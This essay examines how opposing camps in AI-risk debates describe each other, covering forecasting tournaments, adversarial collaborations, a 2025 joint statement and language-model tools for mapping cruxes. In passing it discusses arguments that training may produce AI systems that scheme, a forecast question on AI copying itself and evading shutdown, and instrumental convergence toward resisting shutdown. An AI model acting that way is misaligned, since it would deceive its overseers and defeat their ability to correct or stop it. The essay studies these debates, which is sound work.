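In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (February 2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attacked an argument that AI systems are likely to scheme, or behave well in training only to gain power later. The argument is that training will probably produce a schemer because many more possible goals would lead a system to scheme than to behave well sincerely. Belrose and Pope replied that similar counting would show that neural networks should memorise their training examples and fail on new ones, because far more functions do that than generalise. Since real networks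 do generalise, Belrose and Pope concluded that this kind of counting provides no evidence.

Evan Hubinger, who studies alignment at Claude's developer, Anthropic, replied in a comment that Belrose and Pope had basically no chance of passing his ideological Turing test. He accepted that some people make the simple argument, but said his own was different and more mathematical. The argument they criticised does exist, since they quoted a 2023 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that discusses such an argument at length. Their criticism therefore applied to some members of the camp but not to Hubinger. A map could avoid this problem by naming who makes each version of an argument.

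### People who fear catastrophe describing everyone else

AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* is a good example of a description that the other side could check. AI Impacts, a research group that takes the risk of catastrophe seriously, interviewed Hanson in September 2019 and published a summary and transcript with his permission. The summary says he thinks it is too early to put much effort into the problem, because we will know more later. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, he still thought it much too early for strong regulation, and said that an early apocalypse would need too many unlikely things to coincide. AI Impacts had described him accurately on this point, at least. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, whose writer is highly worried about doom, takes another precaution by quoting Hanson's own words before answering them.

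Other descriptions were inaccurate. Bensinger's misreading of MacAskill's review, for example, made the two sides look further apart than they were, much as the students' guesses had.

Bristow and colleagues describe mutual distrust between two groups they call Ethics, which studies harms such as biased algorithms, and Alignment, which studies loss of control over powerful systems. Each side doubts that the other's stated concern is its real one. People in Ethics accuse Alignment of neglecting harms that fall mainly on minorities. They also complain that people in Alignment have dismissed their concerns as arguments about status or as politically one-sided "pet issues".

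Bristow and colleagues selected these complaints to illustrate stereotypes, and did not count how often people make them. They also found that both groups think technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously, want robust regulation, and support many of the same proposals. Anyone who knew only the complaints would probably underestimate this agreement, as the pro-choice students underestimated how many opponents expected more deaths.

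*The Compendium* (2024), by Connor Leahy and four co-authors who want to stop the race to superintelligence, sorts those driving that race into utopists, big technology companies, accelerationists, zealots and opportunists. It places Anthropic among the utopists, who want to build AGI to control the future and bring about the world they hope for. Few people would call themselves zealots or opportunists, so the names contain a judgement.

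Anthropic's publications support part of the description. In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped that AI could achieve decades of medical progress in a few years, and wanted democracies to stay ahead in developing it. But the company's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) gives another reason for building advanced models, which is that much safety research can only be done on them. Critics may find this reason unconvincing or self-serving, but a reader who knows only the label "utopist" won't know about it.

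### What could push the errors in one direction

Mapmakers tend to arrange a dispute around the questions that matter most to them. A Pause author who makes danger the main question will make Build look less concerned about danger, and a Build author who asks who will get there first will make Pause look willing to lose. In a parallel from politics, Graham and colleagues suggest that liberals who give little weight to loyalty, authority and purity may not recognise these as moral concerns, and may conclude that conservatives simply lack compassion. They also cite a study by Chambers and Melnyk, in which partisans thought their adversaries were mainly opposing the partisans' values when the adversaries were actually promoting their own.

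A single number can also distort a map. Many people who discuss AI risk ask each other for their "p(doom)", the probability they give to a catastrophe. In *Varieties of Doom*, the writer reports sometimes answering 12%, but felt that the number matched no specific belief because "doom" combined several ideas. The writer also disagreed with people who decided that anyone above 10% is a "doomer" for whom the right course of action is already settled. A map that used this threshold would place the writer in a camp because of a number they didn't think meant much.

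Outsiders also tend to hear from a camp's loudest members. Yudkin told VOA that people trying to learn about the other side are "actually hearing the voices of the most extreme contingent". In his survey, people who followed the news most of the time were almost three times as inaccurate about the other side as those who followed it only now and then, and people who posted about politics online were less accurate than those who didn't. Frequent exposure may have misled them, or people with exaggerated ideas may follow politics more closely. *Why partisans feel hated* notes that few studies have examined what causes these misperceptions. A mapmaker who learns about Build from social media will probably meet its most combative members first.

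Philip Trammell, an economist, described a subtler problem in *But Have They Engaged with the Arguments?* (2019). Suppose 100 people read an argument with five steps, and at each step a fifth of the remaining readers find it unconvincing and stop. Only about 33 reach the end, and all of them accept the argument. A worried mapmaker could truthfully report that everyone who studied the whole argument agreed with it, and wrongly conclude that the other 67 had not engaged with it. To describe those 67 fairly, the mapmaker would have to report which step each of them rejected.

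Sceptics can use the same selection effect to dismiss the experts. An article that Hanson quotes in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* reports that the median AI expert put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 3.9%, while the median for people with strong forecasting records was 0.38%. One explanation in the article is that the experts may have chosen their field because they already thought it important. That could explain some of the difference, but it doesn't identify which of the experts' arguments is wrong, and a map that gave only this explanation would leave out their reasons.

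A very large disagreement can make the other side seem insincere. Bristow and colleagues think that the chance of AI escaping human control is one of the root disagreements between Ethics and Alignment, and that it affects how far each assumes the other is acting in good faith. People who consider that outcome almost impossible may find it hard to believe that anyone sincerely fears it, and so look for another motive, such as money, status or ideology. People who think extinction is likely may find it just as hard to believe that a company that keeps building AI is sincere. In both cases, the mapmaker can't see a reason for the other side's position and takes that as evidence that the other side doesn't have one.

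### Camps that seldom get to answer

Hanson had no trouble publishing his views, but others could still leave him out of the discussion. In *Why not wait on AI risk?* (2022), he wrote that he had been part of the conversation when it was starting, but that others in it seemed not to have engaged with him for years. People writing new maps could have kept repeating old summaries of his position without asking whether it had changed.

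People in China may have even less chance to correct descriptions of them in English-language maps. In *AI Risks*, China appears mainly as the rival in the warriors' story, a "surveillance-rich society" that might overtake the United States. Schneier and Sanders doubt that any one country will win a monopoly on AI, but they quote nobody in China. The invented map of Pause and Build also leaves out the rivals' views. Build's main reason is that rivals would cheat on an agreement, but the map has no column for the rivals' own position.

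If asked, Build's rivals might say that they would stop building if Build's country did, but that they expect it to cheat. Both sides would then have the same crux and fear, and evidence about inspections could matter to both. Or the rivals might say that they would refuse a halt under any conditions, in which case better inspections would achieve nothing. A reader can't learn which of these is true from a map that records only Build's opinion of its rivals.

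The word "China" also covers people with different aims. A sentence such as "China is securing its supply of AI chips" might refer to smugglers, a company buying chips that are still legal, or officials paying for new factories. An American author would probably distinguish between Google, a chip smuggler and the Department of Commerce rather than call all three "America".

Some Chinese views are easy to find. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the computer scientist Andrew Yao signed a statement with Bengio, Stuart Russell and others on what no AI system should be allowed to do, including copying itself without human approval. Although Yao doesn't speak for the government or for Chinese companies, his signature is enough to refute a map on which nobody in China takes the loss of control seriously. A mapmaker could ask him and his colleagues to comment on an entry before publishing it.

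### How far the AI cases agree

These examples don't show that people who fear catastrophe misdescribe others more often than others misdescribe them. Each side has described the other both well and badly. Most of the bad descriptions came to light because somebody complained, and camps rarely write essays about being described correctly, so accurate maps are harder to find and probably more common than the examples suggest.

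Most of the bad descriptions explain a position partly by what its holders feel, want or belong to. Hanson, Schneier and Sanders, Gebru and Torres, and *The Compendium* all do this, and Ethics and Alignment do it to each other. The students in the Robinson study likewise thought ideology had influenced other people more than themselves. Belrose and Pope are an exception because they described an argument, though not Hubinger's.

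These maps mostly got the other side's recommendation right. Hanson knew that his opponents wanted tighter control of AI, and *The Compendium* correctly reported that Anthropic was building AI. A reader with time to check only one thing in a map by an opposing camp should therefore check whether the reason it gives for a recommendation appears anywhere in the described camp's own writing.

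## What changes when opposing camps write the map together?

A joint map is written or signed by members of opposing camps. A camp that helps write it can supply its own reasons and refuse sentences that misstate them. Joint maps give the camps more power than author review, which only lets them object, because co-authors can also withhold their names.

Researchers who disagree sometimes work together in a similar way, called adversarial collaboration. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the usual rules. Each side must show that it can describe the other's views fairly, and the two sides then agree in advance on what data would move each towards the other. A neutral umpire often enforces these rules. The first rule resembles Rogers's restatement rule, and the second is a search for cruxes.

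The result depends largely on what each camp can veto. Suppose Pause and Build, who disagree about whether rivals would keep an agreement to halt, write the row on cooperation together. If each camp can veto any sentence, they may settle on "It is uncertain whether rivals would keep an agreement." Both can sign that, but it hides the belief that matters most to Build. If each camp can veto only sentences about its own beliefs, both positions stay in the row and neither camp can soften the other's. Only joint claims then need approval from both. Where the camps can't agree on a joint claim, they can print two versions side by side and, if possible, say what evidence would decide between them.

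### The 2022 tournament

The largest attempt to bring opposing views of AI risk together began as a forecasting contest. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the chances of various disasters and tried to persuade each other. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease or climate. Others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

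Forecasters can't be rewarded after the fact for correctly predicting extinction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers instead offered participants money for persuasive arguments, for predicting intermediate events such as a small pandemic, and for guessing what other participants would guess, a method called reciprocal scoring. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had recommended measures of this kind for questions that resist objective scoring. They are also useful for a crux map because they test whether people know what others believe.

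In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Four months of discussion barely changed either view. The participants most worried about AI also overestimated others' long-range forecasts of AI risk.

This is the opposite of the error in the studies of American partisans, who overestimated how far their opponents' views were from their own, while the worried forecasters underestimated the distance. A map by one of them might therefore describe the sceptics' position correctly but give them too high a probability. However, "others" here means other participants in general, so the result doesn't show how well experts and superforecasters predicted each other as groups. It also doesn't cover the reasons behind the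 numbers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* adds that the people who were best at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk. This could be because anyone who assumes that other people think as they do will predict well if their own estimate is near the middle of the group, and badly if it is far above it. The result does not by itself show that sceptics understand the worried better than the worried understand them.

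The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares forecasts with outcomes on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, and finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that individual accuracy on these questions did not correlate with beliefs about existential risk. So readers can't use the forecasting record so far to settle the argument.

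### Eight weeks of structured disagreement

Some readers of the tournament results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly absorbed the arguments for worry. Others thought the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them. FRI tested both suspicions with a smaller group in April and May 2023 and published its findings in 2024.

The project recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended or approved many of them. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

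Most of the debate took place on a private forum. Every two weeks each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, where they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. FRI's staff moderated about 35 of these calls and stepped in on the forum when exchanges turned combative. The staff wrote the final report themselves, after showing participants results and taking suggested revisions to the staff's interpretations. Participants could influence the description of their disagreement but couldn't veto it, so the report falls somewhere between author review and a joint map.

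At the end, everyone listed the three best arguments put forward by each side. Rosenberg and colleagues grouped the answers and judged that each side could summarise the other well. Their lists allow a rough check. The sceptics' own arguments fall under six headings:

- Many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100.
- Killing everyone is hard.
- Theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples.
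- There is too little evidence that AI systems will want to harm large numbers of people.
- People will probably solve the problems of alignment and control.
- 2100 is too soon.

The concerned group's summary has headings for the first three and for people's ability to control dangerous technology, but none for doubts about AI systems' motives or about timing, though a few individual comments touch on both. The sceptics did slightly better at summarising the concerned group's position, matching about five of that group's six headings, perhaps because the organisers had given them more help. The sceptics read a series of essays by Karnofsky before the project, and most attended three question sessions with experts on AI risk during it.

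The sceptics also credited the concerned side with an argument it made much less often itself, that a sufficiently terrible outcome justifies great caution even if it is unlikely. They may have found this the most convincing argument for worry. But presenting it on a map as the concerned side's position would be the same mistake as turning Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction into a claim about tolerable risk, since most of the concerned group thought the outcome was not especially unlikely.

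Seven of the eleven sceptics and six of the eleven concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group, while one sceptic and three concerned participants were dissatisfied. Some people on both sides still thought the other side was misreading them. Participants did not take an ideological Turing test, and nobody asked them directly whether the other side had understood them.

### What they believed, and what might have changed it

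The groups started and finished very far apart on the main question. An existential catastrophe here means extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The table gives each group's median answer.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (at the start) | 0.10% | 25% |
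| The same (at the end) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people at the thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes at least one of several very bad outcomes in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force deciding the future | 2450 | 2045 |

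Argument only partly explains the small convergence between the camps. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. They had learned this from the news rather than from the sceptics.

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. FRI turned the most promising into 33 questions that people answered in about ten minutes each, and four that they studied for about an hour. Nearly all asked about events by 2030. For each event, participants estimated how likely it was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. From these answers, the researchers calculated what each person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe should be if the event didn't happen.

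They then measured how much uncertainty the answer to each question would remove on average. Take one of their examples, a concerned person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. There is a one-in-five chance of some reassuring event, after which this person would say 6.2%. Without it they would say 29.7%. These figures are consistent, because 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% is 25%. A standard measure of uncertainty about an event with probability p is

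H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

At 25%, the person's uncertainty is H(0.25), or 0.562. After the answer arrives, it will average 0.2 × H(0.062) + 0.8 × H(0.297), which is about 0.533. The question therefore removes about 5% of the person's uncertainty, whereas knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all of it. In both groups, at least half of the participants had a question that was about this informative or more so, but it was seldom the same question. The medians for a few of the questions show why.

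| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens: sceptics / concerned | Sceptics' risk estimate if yes / if no | Concerned group's risk estimate if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% / 25% | 1% / 0.10% | 25% / 22.8% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 3% / 20% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 6% / 32.4% |
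| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% / 30% | 1% / 0.02% | 28% / 16.7% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 2% / 11.5% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 40% / 18.9% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 20% / 10% | 0.12% / 0.10% | 20% / 23.8% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 10% / 25% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 25% / 25% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so a row does not describe any one person.)

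The question in the first row was the best for bringing the groups together. Its answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair, one from each group, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, a reduction of roughly 5%. Sceptics would become ten times as worried if testers found these abilities, but they gave such a finding only a 1% chance. Concerned participants would be somewhat reassured if years passed without such a finding.

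The mathematics row already looks settled. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published that month. If the question meant this sort of event, the sceptics forecast it better, since they had thought it twice as likely as the other group had. But by their own 2023 answers, neither group should have changed its view of the danger much. A map that listed mathematical ability as a crux would have led readers to expect the groups to reconcile, or at least one of them to back down, when neither had reason to.

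### Was the map wrong, or did the disagreement lie deeper?

The 5% figure is low partly because of arithmetic, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the real cruxes were missed. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Confident people must therefore expect their estimates to stay roughly where they are. FRI also asked about only one event at a time. Several surprises together might move people much further, but nobody gave an estimate for combinations.

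The wording of the questions also hid some cruxes. One crux for both groups was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and avoid shutdown. But the question about it relied on poor evidence, four published demonstrations, and had no value for the median person on either side. One participant said such demonstrations would not be difficult to produce, and another objected that everything depended on who judged them.

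People may also have imagined different events when they read the same words. Someone who expects dangerous AI may read that an AI resisted being shut down and picture a system defying a government, while a sceptic pictures one that meets the definition on a technicality. Camps writing a map together could catch this by each describing how they picture the event.

Even so, better questions about the years before 2030 probably wouldn't have closed most of the gap. The two groups gave similar odds of very capable AI by 2100 and not very different odds of something terrible within a thousand years, but their dates for AI taking over as the main force in the world were 405 years apart. These dates reflected different starting points. Sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants began from what has often happened to large animals after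 humans, a cleverer species, arrived. Concerned participants also had more trust than the sceptics in theoretical arguments with several steps. It is hard to think of an event by 2030 that would show either group which of these habits of thought to give up.

For each group, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggests this is probably because a change of mind among trusted people would mean that surprising information had emerged. Such a change would be a useful signal but a poor entry on a map, because readers still wouldn't know what the information was.

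The study therefore suggests that any map tracing these groups' disagreement to economic growth or coding ability in the next few years is probably wrong about them. A map that traces it to how quickly the world can change, or how far to trust a long argument, may well be right, although nobody can test those parts by 2030.

FRI looked for beliefs that would change a probability, whereas a crux on a strategy map has to change a recommendation. One sceptic saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% chance that 60% of humanity dies and a 25% chance, since "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". For this person, even a belief that greatly changed the estimate might not be a crux. Someone else in the same group might think policy should change at 5%. FRI wasn't studying policy, so the groups could have agreed on much of it despite failing to agree on a probability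 after eight weeks.

It is also not unusual for adversaries to finish a project without agreeing. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% said that they or their adversary had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and about 41% gave complicated answers. One scholar in the last group said the studies had shown when their collaborator's intuition held and when their own did. Showing when each camp's view holds would be a good result for a map of AI strategy disagreement.

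### Conversations with the corrections left in

Opponents can also work on each other's summaries without setting out to produce a joint text. In late 2021 Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, set up a series of written conversations about how hard alignment is, and published nearly complete transcripts. In the first, Yudkowsky argued in a Discord chat with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who is more hopeful than he is, and Nate Soares moderated. Ngo and Soares wrote summaries as the conversation went on. Others replied to the summaries in shared documents, and MIRI published both along with the chat.

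The debate was lopsided at first, because Ngo spent much of it questioning Yudkowsky's views. Ngo then wrote up his own beliefs so that other people could question them. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* reproduces the write-up with their comments beside the passages they address. Readers can see which sentence drew an objection, which they usually can't in a polished joint text.

Another researcher, Rohin Shah, summarised the debate for his alignment newsletter. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) includes his draft summary and the discussion of it that came before the final version, and notes that Shah revised the summary before publication.

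Access to the speaker also helps mapmakers interpret loaded words. Yudkowsky had said that success would now take a "miracle", which an outsider could easily report as despair or as a hope for luck. MIRI's summary calls the word hyperbolic and explains that it means a "positive model violation", in which something turns out better than he would predict from his understanding of the problem. According to the summary, no single miracle seems likely enough to focus on, so he favours work that would help in many situations, such as building the capacity for large alignment experiments behind closed doors. Without that explanation, a map might list him as someone who thinks nothing is worth doing.

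These records are very long, and few people will read them to check one line on a map. They also show what particular people thought in particular months. They may be most useful as a source for mapmakers, who can quote a restatement together with the reply it received.

### The 2025 joint statement

Two well-known accounts of AI's future appeared in April 2025. *AI 2027* described a rapid rise to superintelligence once AI systems automate AI research. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicted that AI would bring gradual change, as electricity and the internet did. In their newsletter of the same name, Narayanan and Kapoor explained why a middle ground between the two accounts was hard to find, and observed that it is hard to understand one worldview while committed to another.

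That July, Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, attended a two-day workshop where people looked for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. In November, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) set out eleven points on which both sides agreed. According to the version in Asterisk, Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher who had also been at the workshop, wrote the first draft from conversations with the others. They rewrote it several times until everyone was satisfied that it represented their views, so in effect each of them could block any sentence.

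About half of the points are predictions. Both sides expected most existing benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) to reach their limits soon, and both thought that at the end of 2029 AI might still fail at ordinary errands such as booking a flight to Paris. Both expected AI to matter at least as much as the internet. They agreed that AI alignment is unsolved, that current systems should not control critical infrastructure on their own, and that developers should face independent audits. Both thought a secret burst of rapid AI progress would be dangerous.

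Where they disagreed, the text usually gives the shared claim and then says what each side adds to it:

| Shared claim | *AI as Normal Technology* authors | *AI 2027* authors |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI (roughly, AI that can do virtually everything people can, faster and more cheaply) would not be a normal technology if it arrived within ten years | It would have to learn from the real world, which limits the pace | More likely than not, it will arrive within ten years |
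| High benchmark scores overstate how useful AI is in practice | The gap is large, and people will outperform AI at many jobs for at least 50 years | The gap is smaller, and some tests are good evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research |
| Nobody should rely on alignment as the only defence | Other controls will help to manage the effects of AI | Other controls will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman |

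The first row is cleverly worded so that both sides can accept a conditional statement while disagreeing about whether its condition will be met. A reader who saw only the shared column would think they had settled a much larger question.

One of the notes is a small example of restatement and correction. The first shared point is that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI arrives. The note corrects this on behalf of the *AI 2027* authors, whose "more nuanced view" is that AI would stop being normal as it approached strong AGI, perhaps somewhat before reaching it. The difference could be important if AI spent several years matching the best people in many jobs but not in all of them, because the uncorrected sentence would commit these authors to calling those years normal. Anyone who copies only the numbered points will lose this correction.

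The statement lists agreements better than it lists cruxes. One reader commented that the main dispute was whether progress is limited chiefly by AI's own ability or by the slowness of the outside world, and asked what evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. The statement doesn't answer this, but the authors said they were working together on measurements that would help tell the two futures apart.

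It also aged quickly. All the signatories expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, although those from *AI 2027* said they only barely agreed. Their median dates ran from 2030 to 2035. A year later, in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. People who hold that view could hardly sign the same sentence today. Both sides had also expected AI to still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, which is hard to reconcile with the mathematics of October 2026.

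Joel Predd, James Baker and colleagues at the research organisation RAND had a similar aim in the more recent *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (2026). They argue that people need to keep meaningful control of their lives alongside AI, and that this requires enough stability between competing powers. They present this as their own diagnosis, which may be a good basis for agreement but doesn't show that any rival camp has agreed to it.

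### Vague sentences and agreeable people

One objection to joint maps is that authors who can veto each other will end up with sentences too weak to be wrong. The 2025 statement partly supports this. Its heading on benchmarks says that most will "likely" reach their limits soon, but the detailed version, which names particular tests and the years 2027 and 2028, says only that this is "possible". Another heading rules out AI making important decisions, but the text below it is about current systems. A note adds that the *AI 2027* authors might later hand over such decisions to systems rigorously shown to be safe.

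On the other hand, the statement names tests, dates and each side's remaining disagreements, which is more than many single-author maps do. Its shared passages are the vaguest. Sentences that begin with one side's names are much more specific, presumably because the other side had no reason to water them down. This is a good reason to let each camp veto only a map's descriptions of that camp.

Agreement on policy can also hide disagreement about reasons, even when the wording is clear. *Artificial Intelligence in Spiritual Care* describes a panel in which 86.8% agreed that AI must not perform sacraments or lead rituals, but only 70.8% agreed that such rituals would be invalid or inappropriate. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. This is often a sensible way to make policy, but a crux map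 also needs the reasons, because two camps that support audits for different reasons may react in opposite ways when the audits find nothing.

*The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports an experiment from an adversarial collaboration on theories of consciousness, warns of a similar problem with shared tests. Insisting on predictions from every theory can push researchers towards peripheral questions. The equivalent for AI would be a precise forecast about 2030 that both camps are happy to make but neither cares about. Six of FRI's questions were of this kind, but only measurement showed that they had no value for the median person on either side.

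The other common objection is that people willing to write with their opponents are unusually moderate. FRI's participants were not moderate in their estimates, because FRI chose people who disagreed strongly. The concerned group's first answers ranged from 4% to 65%, and the sceptics' from one in a billion to 3%. But the organisers also chose people for being collaborative, which excluded those who think the other side is dishonest or not worth talking to. Those people may differ from the participants in their reasons as well as their temperament. Even the most worried participant's estimate was well below the 98% or more that Nanda attributed to Yudkowsky and Soares.

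The 2025 statement has a narrower range of authors. Yudkowsky and Soares did not sign it, and neither did anyone who wants to race China. It shows what two groups of writers share, and it would be a mistake to read it as an agreement between everyone who fears AI and everyone who doesn't. Some collaborations also fail after they start. A comment on *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk* describes an earlier contest for adversarial collaborations from which many teams dropped out because coordination took so much work. Readers therefore see joint texts only from the pairs who managed to finish.

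The organisers of a joint map can reduce this bias by publishing the names of the people they invited, with permission, and saying who declined or left. They can also borrow from the tournament and ask each co-author to predict the other camp's answers before the first meeting. If Pause's delegates guess that Build puts the odds of alignment at 90%, but Build's members put them at about 50%, the error is recorded before the co-authors meet and feel pressure to be polite.

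## Can language models describe each camp, or check a map?

Finding members of a camp and waiting for their replies takes weeks, while a language model will describe any camp within seconds. Mapmakers can have a model write the map by reading what people have published and recording where each of them stands. They can also have it play a member of a camp and judge whether an entry sounds right, instead of asking real members.

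### Models that write the map

Talk to the City (T3C) uses a language model to summarise what many people said in interviews or surveys. It normally puts the most common opinions first. *Finding cruxes in T3C* describes a prototype that uses four steps to look for disagreements instead.

1. A model sorts the speakers' comments by topic and extracts the claims each person makes, keeping the quotation behind every claim.
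2. For each subtopic, the model reads the claims with the speakers' names attached. It then writes a new statement, called a crux claim, that would split the speakers as evenly as possible, lists who would agree and who would disagree, and explains why.
3. The program scores each speaker on each crux claim: 0.5 for agreeing, 1 for disagreeing and 0 if the speaker's opinion is unknown.
4. The program then compares the crux claims in pairs. A speaker who answers both claims the same way adds 0 to the pair's score, one who answers them differently adds 1, and one whose opinion on either is unknown adds 0.5. The pairs with the highest totals count as the most controversial.

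Suppose there are three speakers. Ada belongs to the Pause camp, Ben belongs to the Build camp, and Cleo expects AI to spread slowly and has written nothing about treaties.

| Crux claim | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Rivals would keep an agreement to halt | Agrees (0.5) | Disagrees (1) | Unknown (0) |
| B. Developers can make very capable AI do what they intend | Disagrees (1) | Agrees (0.5) | Agrees (0.5) |
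| C. AI will do nearly all office and research work within ten years | Disagrees (1) | Agrees (0.5) | Disagrees (1) |

Ada and Ben each give different answers to A and B, and Cleo's view of A is unknown, so A and B score 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. A and C also score 2.5. B and C score 1, because only Cleo answers them differently.

These totals depend on how the model words each claim. If it had written A as "Rivals would break an agreement to halt", Ada would disagree with both A and B, Ben would agree with both, and the pair's score would fall from 2.5 to 0.5 without anyone changing their mind. A pair can also reach the maximum of 3 when all three speakers accept the same claim and reject the other, even though they then agree about both. The prototype can also sort claims by how many speakers agree and disagree with each, which is a safer guide to disagreement.

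A claim the speakers disagree on may not be a crux. Ada and Ben disagree on Claim B, but Ben would keep building even if he changed his mind about it. The model is asked who would agree with a claim, but not what would change anyone's recommendation. Its instructions also reduce probabilities to yes or no. The table records a yes for Ben, who gives alignment about even odds, and a no for Ada, who gives powerful AI within ten years a 40% chance.

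The developer tried the prototype on extracts from up to ten essays about the future of AI, and in one result the model misattributed a view. It listed Katja Grace of AI Impacts as disagreeing with a crux claim, and wrongly gave her reason as a belief that work on AI capabilities was crucial for learning to do alignment research. Her essay does contain the statement that such work is "so helpful for learning on the path to working on alignment", but it appears in a list of other people's opinions that she was responding to.

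The developer found this error by tracing the claim to its quotation and then opening the essay. The quotation alone would have seemed to support the claim. The program had cut the essays into blocks of 3,000 or 4,000 characters, so the model may sometimes receive an opinion without the sentence that identifies whose it is. Other results also looked suspicious. The output included a disagreement between Grace and Yudkowsky, who are usually on the same side, but none between the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and the more cautious Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Some of these results may be right, but the pipeline has no step in which the speakers check them.

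Longterm Wiki goes further and has language models write whole pages. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, does most of the work, and a basic page costs about $3 to $6. The pages on disagreements present positions in their strongest form and attribute probabilities to sceptics. The site's creator warns that Claude estimates many of the percentages and that any without a citation may well be guesses. An invented 5% under a sceptic's name looks the same as a 5% the sceptic gave in an interview. The wiki also tries to represent roughly the median longtermist's view, so it describes sceptics from one camp's perspective, even though a language model writes the pages.

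An author can reduce both risks by requiring a dated quotation for every position and leaving the cell blank if there isn't one. Someone should then read the passage around each quotation. A model can still help find those passages, which takes most of the time when a camp has published hundreds of essays.

### Models that play a member

A model asked to speak as a member of a group may sound more like an outsider imitating a member than like an actual member. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, tested this with 3,200 people and four models, run in July and August 2023: GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama-2-Chat 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B. For 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability, they collected answers from members, from outsiders answering as members, and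 from models told to answer as members. They then used six measures of similarity to test whether the models' answers were closer to those of members or outsiders.

One question asked what it is like to belong to the group in America today. Four models and six measures gave 24 comparisons for each identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On two questions about topics where identity might affect opinions, such as immigration, the count for White people fell to 15 of 48, compared with 32 for non-binary people and 27 for people with impaired vision. The effect did not appear when the task was to judge whether phrases were offensive.

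Wang and colleagues think this happens because people seldom state their identity when they write online. Text that mentions blindness is often written by sighted people about blind people, so a model learns to associate the word with what outsiders say. When asked about immigration as someone with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". A blind person discussing immigration would probably give their blindness far less weight. Caplan suspected that people pretending to be atheists did something similar when they dwelt on the problem of evil.

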